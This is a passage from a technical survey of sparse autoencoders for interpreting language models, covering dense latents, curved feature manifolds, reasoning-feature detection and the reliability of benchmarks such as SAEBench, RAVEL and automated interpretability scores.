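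Sun and colleagues did this for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last, using TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, removing the dense subspace left almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The control matched the number of latents but not the variance they explain. Dense directions contribute on nearly every token, so step 3 probably removed much more variance than the control. Stricter controls would be to remove an equally variable subspace chosen some other way, or to repeat the experiment on a network with random weights. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Removing the subspace would eliminate these latents too, so the disappearance of the dense latents doesn't show that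 each one represented a single dense feature.

### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\ne i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights and $d_i$ its atom. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the authors found no such pairs. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU, and for GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

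Such pairs are useful because the codes are non-negative. Suppose every activation contains a signal of strength $5+t$ along one direction, where $t$ varies around zero. The decoder's offset can supply the constant 5, but $t$ is negative about half the time, so the code needs two opposite atoms. If $t$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the L1 penalty has $\lambda=0.5$, each of the two latents fires on 31% of tokens. One of the two is therefore active on most tokens, to represent a single number.

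### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of dense latents in the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the latents with automatic tests:

| Class | Test | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance from its start above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
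| Meaningful words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | Word class predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Current topic | Steering moves the model's continuation to the expected topic in over 75% of changed cases | Middle layers |
| Output nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in the ten directions that affect the output scores least | Last layers |
| First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | Last layer |
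| Main direction of variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Various layers |

The 21 dense latents that passed the first-letter test at layer 25 made up 20% of all dense latents there, which implies that about 105 of the 16,384 latents are dense. Each dense latent fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so more than ten are active on an average token.

Another 40% of the dense latents at this layer were in the nullspace class. Their directions hardly change the output scores directly, but they affect the activation's length. The model divides each activation by its root-mean-square size before computing the scores, so extra length in these directions shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less certain. When the researchers removed the direction of one pair, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor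 fixed, which supports this explanation.

The topic latents are harder to label. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A language model judged whether steered continuations matched examples of text where each latent had fired. For the best-scoring pairs, it found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent an abstract property that is hard to describe. Across all layers, the classes Sun and colleagues identified cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

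### The case that dense latents are artefacts

In 2024, Gao and colleagues had interpreted the opposed pairs differently. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the less dense member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that it cancelled spurious firing of the other member, and that this was a symptom of failed optimisation.

Two latents can cancel only if they fire on the same token. In a TopK encoder without offsets, latents with exactly opposite encoder weights have exactly opposite pre-activations, so only one of them can be positive. Sun and colleagues found that the paired latents have nearly opposite encoder weights as well as nearly opposite atoms, which fits a pair that shares one signed quantity better than a pair that cancels. Counting how often both latents fire together would test this directly.

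Other evidence for the artefact view is stronger. The number of dense latents depends on the training method. Gated autoencoders had fewer than JumpReLU and TopK ones, and Anthropic's reviewers could not interpret most of the dense latents in a TopK model with 100 active latents. A large enough $k$ also produces dense latents by itself. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues began to see solutions with many dense latents at about $k=256$, and the effect was pronounced at $k=512$. With 2,048 latents and $k=512$, the average latent has to fire on a quarter of all tokens. Even in wide dictionaries, a code with 512 active latents can come close to listing the activation's coordinates along its main directions of variance. At $k=512$, the latents became noticeably less interpretable, and adding more of them barely reduced the error.

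However, the same dense latents appeared at layer 8 regardless of the autoencoder's size and training, which is unlikely if they were an accident of optimisation. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text. The next densest fired on about 35%, more strongly near the beginning. Another fired on about 20% and responded to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the dense subspace than for the individual latents within it. Latents that fire together almost constantly can be replaced by mixtures of one another while increasing the reconstruction error only slightly, so their atoms may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. A penalty on frequent firing, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, reduces the number of dense latents, but the signal they represented is still in the activations. That signal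 either stays in the reconstruction error or spreads over many rarer latents. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties for this reason.

### Very large activations

At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation of the first token in a text is more than ten times as long as those of later tokens. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to attention heads, which can attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. In many language models, the extra length comes from the same few entries of the activation, regardless of the text.

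Squared error magnifies the difference in length. In a text of 64 tokens, a first activation ten times as long as the others has 61% of the total squared length. An autoencoder that reconstructed only this activation could appear to explain most of the variance. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every activation to length 1. Even so, first tokens had the lowest relative error, but replacing their activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than at other positions. Relative error rose at later positions, perhaps because activations there contain more features.

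One of the densest latents at layer 8 was specific to the first position, where its value was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, but it fired on about 30% of all tokens. Only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95% of its firings were at other positions, with much lower values that looked like interference. This latent represents a rare, strong feature and is dense only because these weak activations pass the threshold. Raising the threshold for this latent alone would correct that without removing any subspace.

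### Curves that sparse codes cut into pieces

A feature can be rare and still not fit a single direction. For example, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for years, ages, temperatures and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so these shapes affect its behaviour.

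Four atoms, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can exactly reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two atoms are active everywhere except on the axes, and the L1 penalty averages 1.27 around the circle. Seven evenly spaced atoms reduce that average to 1.07, and each of the seven points that lie directly along an atom needs only that atom, for a penalty of 1. If those points represent the days of the week, both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents favour one latent per weekday over a pair of coordinates.

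For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day, the splitting has no natural end. If only one of $n$ evenly spaced atoms may be active, the average squared error is

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right),$$

which is 6.4% of the squared length for 7 atoms, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a bigger dictionary will keep cutting the circle into smaller pieces.

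Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, one group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold, with no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. In shattering, different atoms cover different regions and rarely fire together. In dilution, which is between the two, many partly redundant atoms fire at each point. Their theorem guarantees capture for an ideal solver if the overlaps between atoms stay below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the dimension of the subspace. This limit is the same as Donoho and Elad's and equals one third for a circle. Non-negative codes complicate the definition of capture, because two atoms with non-negative coefficients reach only part of a plane. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three atoms, unless the decoder's offset shifts it.

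In a test with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK autoencoders with 512 latents captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

The comparison on Llama covered L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had 64 to 256 active latents and explained over 85% of the variance. None of the architectures achieved compact capture. Adding the best latents one by one kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the dimension of its subspace, and further than the extra atoms needed to represent negative values seem to explain. Some of the latents for calendar years responded to the final digit and fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade. Individual latents for weekdays were selective for single days, and the shapes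 of the regions where they fired depended on the activation rule.

A label for one such latent can be correct without describing the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dividing a manifold among latents may also explain why training runs learn different atoms, since many different divisions of a curve reconstruct it equally well. They suggest it may also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, since this pushes the activation off the curve.

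### Variation spread over many directions

Some behaviours may have no low-dimensional shape at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a deliberately simple case. Text that contains step-by-step reasoning often includes a stable cue, such as the word "wait", but the reasoning itself can take countless forms. They model an activation as

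$$x = a\,d_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\, d_i,\qquad t_i \sim \mathcal N\!\Big(0,\frac{s^2}{n}\Big).$$

The cue has strength $a$ along one atom. The rest of the activation has expected squared length $s^2$, spread evenly over $n$ other atoms. The atoms are all perpendicular and all in the dictionary, so any loss comes from the penalty.

With perpendicular atoms, the L1 solution applies the soft threshold to each coefficient separately (here coefficients may be negative). The cue keeps $a-\lambda$. Each of the others has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt n$, so as $n$ grows, fewer of them exceed $\lambda$. Write $u=\lambda\sqrt n/s$ for the threshold in standard deviations, $\phi$ for the standard normal density and $P(u)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$. Integrating the squared soft threshold over the normal distribution gives the expected squared length that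 survives:

$$2s^2\big[(1+u^2)\,P(u)-u\,\phi(u)\big]\ \le\ \frac{2s^2\phi(u)}{u}.$$

The inequality uses the standard bound $P(u)\le\phi(u)/u$. The right-hand side is the bound in Ma and colleagues' theorem, with $\lambda$ converted from their loss, which lacks the factor of one half. Since $\phi(u)$ is proportional to $e^{-u^2/2}$, the surviving part shrinks exponentially with $n$.

For $a=s=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the cue and the spread-out part start with equal squared lengths, and the exact formula gives:

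| Directions $n$ | Cue kept | Spread-out part kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 10 | 64% | 32% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 64% | 0.0006% |

TopK doesn't shrink coefficients, but it has too few places. Ma and colleagues prove that $K$ active latents retain at most a fraction

$$\frac{K}{n}\big(2\ln(2n)+2\big)$$

of the spread-out part. For $K=16$ and $n=1{,}000$ the bound is 28%, and a direct calculation gives about 12%. The cue is so much stronger than any single coefficient of the rest that TopK almost always selects it.

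The theorem predicts that latents which separate reasoning from ordinary text will often detect cues. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues picked the 100 latents that differed most between the two kinds of text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that most activate it into ordinary text. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the latents. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote ordinary texts meant to activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

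These results fit the theorem but don't confirm its mechanism. Selecting latents by their contrast between two kinds of text favours cues regardless of that mechanism, and few latents for any concept might survive ten rounds of adversarial testing. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents, since many latents together could still carry information about reasoning. The even spread of variation is also an assumption. If the variation were concentrated in a few common patterns of reasoning, a dictionary could have an atom for each.

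### What larger dictionaries leave unexplained

A dictionary with unlimited atoms could reconstruct any activation with one active latent, simply by having an atom in every direction. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the error to keep falling towards zero as they added latents. But their formulas fitted the measurements much better with a constant term, an error that remains at any dictionary size. For GPT-4 activations, the fitted constant is

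$$\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln k),$$

as a fraction of the variance. At $k=32$ this is 0.20. For 16 million latents the full formula gives an error of 0.30, so two thirds of it would remain however many latents they added. Raising $k$ to 128 only lowers the constant to 0.18. These figures are extrapolations, and the constant might turn out to fall slowly at sizes nobody has tried.

Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise. They trained autoencoders with 32 active latents on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found that the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Evenly spread variation like that in Ma and colleagues' theorem would look like noise in this test, even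 if the language model uses it. Better encoders are unlikely to remove much of the remaining error with existing dictionaries, because gradient pursuit gained little on Gemma Scope's.

### Alternatives to a purely sparse code

Sun and colleagues suggest autoencoders that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. The simplest version adds a low-rank part to the linear model:

$$x = Dz + Uc + b_d + \varepsilon .$$

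$U$ has $r$ orthonormal columns, and the $r$ coefficients in $c$ can have either sign and carry no penalty. For any sparse code, the best choice is $c=U^\top(x-Dz-b_d)$, which leaves the loss

$$\tfrac12\big\|(I-UU^\top)(x-Dz-b_d)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder that ignores all errors within the subspace of $U$. Sun and colleagues therefore came close to fitting such a model with a fixed $U$ when they removed the dense subspace and retrained. If most of the roughly 105 dense latents at layer 25 form opposed pairs, $r$ would be between 50 and 100, a small part of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

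The dense part has no sparsity penalty, so if $r$ is too large, it also absorbs common sparse features. At $r=d$, nothing remains for the sparse code. A reasonable rule is to use the smallest $r$ for which the retrained autoencoder has few dense latents. The columns of $U$ have no individual meaning, since any rotation of them fits equally well. Researchers would need other methods, such as probes, to find directions for features like position or the next token's first letter. Dense latents in ordinary autoencoders may not align with these directions either, so this may be only a small disadvantage.

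A low-rank part doesn't help with weekdays, which are absent from most tokens. Grouped latents suit them better. A group penalty replaces the sum of individual coefficients with the length of each group of coefficients, $\lambda\sum_g\|z_g\|_2$. For two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients, every point on the unit circle then has the same penalty, so nothing is gained by cutting the circle into pieces. If $y_g$ holds the activation's inner products with a group of perpendicular atoms, the solution is

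$$\hat z_g=\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\|y_g\|_2},\,0\Big)\,y_g ,$$

which shrinks the whole group by one factor and keeps its shape. In the reasoning example with $n=100$, putting the spread-out coefficients in one group would preserve about 64% of their squared length instead of 1.2%. But large groups also collect more noise. Noise of 0.05 in each of 100 directions adds up to a length of about 0.5, so the threshold has to rise with the group's size, and the sizes have to be chosen before training.

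Bhalla and colleagues form groups after training instead. They record whether each latent is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, so a dense latent doesn't look related to everything it fires with. A strongly positive $J_{ij}$ indicates latents that work together, and a strongly negative one indicates latents that cover different parts of the same manifold. On three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the groups best, while similarity between atoms did worse. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Nine latents is a small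 sample for choosing between measures. Bhalla and colleagues also regard grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

Bilinear autoencoders change the latents themselves. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two projections of the activation,

$$f_j=(l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x),$$

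and the decoder reconstructs all products $x_ax_b$ of the activation's entries instead of the entries themselves. Sums of such latents describe curved surfaces. For example, a latent that computes $x_1^2$ and another that computes $x_2^2$ add up to the squared distance from the origin in that plane, which is the same for every day of the week. The sum indicates whether a weekday is present, and other combinations of products indicate which one.

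A 768-dimensional activation has 589,824 such products, but training doesn't have to list them because the squared error depends only on the latents and the inner products between their weights. The computation still grows with the square of the number of latents. Dooms and Gauderis encourage sparsity by penalizing the ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean length of each latent's values across a batch.

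Dooms and Gauderis could read some shapes directly from the trained weights, without first collecting examples. One was an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Their method always gives $x$ and $-x$ the same latents, so it cannot distinguish opposite points on a circle centred on the origin, but off-centre circles avoid this problem. They call the method an initial step. Their examples show that it can find curved features, but not that it finds them more reliably than grouped sparse latents would.

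## Testing whether the recovered features are right

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute, because at a low L0 a dictionary that mixes features can reconstruct better than the correct one. Researchers therefore rely on several indirect checks, and a wrong dictionary can pass any one of them.

### Matching atoms to known features

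Synthetic data provides the true directions, but the comparison still needs a rule for deciding which atom stands for which feature. Suppose three true features point along the axes of a three-dimensional space and training has produced three atoms of length 1. The cosine similarities are then the atoms' coordinates:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
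| Atom 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Atom 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we score each atom by its nearest feature, the average similarity is 0.85, even though no atom is close to feature 2. A one-to-one matching avoids this problem. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total similarity, which here pairs atom 1 with feature 2, atom 2 with feature 1 and atom 3 with feature 3, for an average of 0.78. Repeatedly taking the best remaining pair would give only 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.7, the dictionary has recovered two of the three features.

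The matched average is the dictionary score that Choi and colleagues reported. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) adds an F1 score that measures whether each latent fires on the same inputs as its feature. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the dictionary score stayed high at high L0, but F1 fell for most methods once L0 passed its best value.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on a hard recovery problem with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. Every autoencoder had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, though these other three methods each explained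 about two thirds of the variance. In a second test, feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four methods explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

The unequal frequencies help explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs decently with so few correct atoms. In that distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings and the rarest 35% for less than 0.2%, so an autoencoder can miss the rarest third of the features with almost no effect on its reconstruction error.

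This problem may be harder than recovering features from real activations. With these numbers, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 101, so 100 dimensions are roughly half of what Barin-Pacela and colleagues' solver needed even when it was given the dictionary. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the atoms were still recoverable, at least with equal frequencies. TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. Synthetic tests cannot show whether a language model's features resemble those in either dataset.

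### Agreement between training runs

The same matching can compare two dictionaries trained on a real model from different random seeds. If the activations determine the features, both runs should find the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match latents between autoencoders twice, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

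Longer training raised agreement, while more latents and a higher $k$ lowered it. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 loss had higher agreement than TopK autoencoders, and the abstract reports that this held for ReLU even at equal sparsity.

Runs with different seeds can agree on a wrong feature, because feature absorption and a low L0 push every run towards similar errors. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since many unshared latents had good explanations, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Feature splitting explains the disagreement better than the idea that each run draws a random sample from one fixed list of real features. There are many ways to split a broad feature into narrow ones, whereas random samples from a fixed list should overlap more as dictionaries grow, and larger dictionaries overlapped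 less.

A prior on the weights can raise agreement across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Their atoms had unit length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. With TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M, the proportion of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

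The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. Only 1,699 of 16,384 remained at an L0 of 40, so the percentage of shared latents rose much more than their number, which went from at most 330 to about 600. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share a larger fraction of their latents anyway, so an ordinary autoencoder with 1,700 latents might do as well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it largely would, but they left that comparison for future work.

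They also steered the model with single atoms, and a language model judged whether the text moved towards the latent's described meaning. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty, but these rates include only latents for which the explanation step worked, which were all 300 sampled latents without the penalty and 185 of 300 with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8%, too close to 6.3% to rule out chance.

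### Explanations, probes and interventions

Automated interpretability has one language model describe a latent, then measures how well another can use that description to predict when the latent fires. If half of the test texts activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5. The method favours simple latents, since one that fires on a single word is easy to describe. It also checks the predictions only against the latent's own activations, so a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" can still score almost perfectly.

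Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Researchers pick the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ means that one latent tracks the concept. The test covers only labelled concepts, and with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one may match the labels by chance.

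Neither measure tests whether the model uses a latent. RAVEL, a causal editing test, does this by copying selected latents from the code for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris" and letting the model continue the text. After a clean edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the chosen attribute and preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

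Two further tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much removing the gender latents corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

### Seven methods on SAEBench

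In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied these five measures to more than 200 autoencoders, along with tests of reconstruction, absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Their main comparison used autoencoders with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU with L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences shrank, but p-annealing and ReLU still did worse than the others.

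The rankings differed on other measures. P-annealing consistently beat Gated on absorption, although Gated preserved predictions better. ReLU with L1 did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing results. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka led on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

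Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains Matryoshka's lead. As an ordinary dictionary grows, several narrow latents replace a general one, so a labelled concept is spread across them. Matryoshka's nested groups keep the general latents useful, but probably reduce accuracy, since the first atoms must work for the small groups as well as the full dictionary. The results at different widths fit this explanation: between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for every other method but only slightly worse for Matryoshka.

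Matryoshka's lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it had no advantage on SCR with Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent the labelled concepts too weakly. Those concepts are mostly broad, such as professions and first letters, which favours Matryoshka because it is designed to protect broad latents.

### Noise in the scores

Chanin scored one unchanged Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. From the spread of the results, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

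| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP are noisy, but a more serious problem is that they can score worse autoencoders higher. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as training progressed. On synthetic data, an autoencoder with perfect atoms and codes had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained ones when 10 latents were removed. Chanin advises against using either measure. Setting them aside leaves Matryoshka's leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, although the audit didn't cover absorption.

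Sparse probing scores tracked the true dictionary score fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the dictionary could contain. But probing accuracy levels off early. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the dictionary scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The thresholds in the table cover only scoring noise, and training adds more. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. On several measures, including single-latent probing with five datasets, a different version scored best with each seed.

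### Autoencoders on random networks

An interpretability score that reflects what a model has learned should be lower for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings the trained and random models had similar scores, especially when the models were larger. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

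One possible explanation is that text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. A random network still produces related activations each time the same word appears, so an autoencoder can learn latents for words. In that case the autoencoder describes the random network correctly, but a high score would not be evidence of learned computation.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how specific the latents were. If $p_t$ is the fraction of a latent's total activation that falls on token type $t$, the entropy

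$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that fires on one token type and 2.08 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random copies it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy alone can't identify good latents, though, because the control with random embeddings also scored high.

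Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with the opposite result. In one, interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' own experiments also showed a wider gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes, so the problem may grow with model size.

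### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixes the atoms at random directions and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder's weights and trains the decoder and thresholds. In the third, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

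| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders and 0.88 for those whose atoms stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures can't be used to establish that features are meaningful.

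"Match" is too strong a word for these results. Random atoms come closest to full training on probing and nearly random atoms come closest on RAVEL, but no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across the paper's layers and models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The probing gap of 0.029 between full training and random atoms is smaller than Chanin's threshold for this version of the test, so noise could hide a real difference. On RAVEL, random atoms gain only 0.05 over an edit that does nothing, compared with 0.22 for full training. On Llama 3 8B, the test could barely separate a failed baseline, which explained no variance but still scored 0.485, from a trained autoencoder, which scored 0.527.

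The baseline that comes closest on RAVEL is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be an atom's starting direction and $f$ a true feature perpendicular to it. The atom $0.8r+0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

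Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the constraint to 0.95, which limits that cosine similarity to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing was still at 0.64 and RAVEL at 0.68, so good scores on these measures don't require accurate atoms. They also consider the objection that groups of latents might represent features together, but with five latents per probe, full training still led the best baseline by only 3 to 8%. They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

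TopK's baselines were competitive on Gemma too, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. This inference is weak because the measures barely respond to the atoms, so they couldn't show whether TopK's atoms were better.

### Competing with simple probes

Another way to judge sparse codes is to compare them with established methods on the same task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on latents under difficult conditions, including scarce data, noisy labels and differences between training and test data, where they expected concept-level latents to help most. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe early successes that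 disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons are stronger evidence about usefulness than about correctness. A linear probe uses the whole activation, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and is trained on labels for the concept in question. Even a correct dictionary could perform worse than a probe if the concept combines many features. The tests also don't cover searching for unlabelled concepts, where an ordinary probe has no labels to train on.

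### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five activation rules and six L0 values. They compared each autoencoder's automated interpretability score with its steering score. To get the steering score, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives 0.

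Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and slightly negative at L0s of about 520 and 820, though the true correlations at those two levels could easily be zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. Interpretability is therefore a poor guide for choosing an autoencoder to steer with. Poor steering doesn't prove that a latent is wrong, since the latent may correctly describe one piece of a curved feature.

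### Comparing two priors fairly

Suppose we want to know whether a heavy-tailed prior, in the form of the log-sum penalty, finds better features than L1 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Give both penalties the same activations in the same order and scaling, 65,536 latents, a ReLU encoder and atoms of unit length.
2. Choose L0 targets of 50, 100 and 200. For each penalty and target, adjust $\lambda$ until L0 on held-out text is within 2% of the target.
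3. Tune the learning rate and the log-sum parameter $\epsilon$ with an equal number of trial runs per penalty. Use half of the 113 probing datasets for tuning and keep the rest for the final scores.
4. Train five final runs per penalty and target. Start the first run of each penalty from the same random weights, do the same for the second, and so on, so that the runs form pairs.
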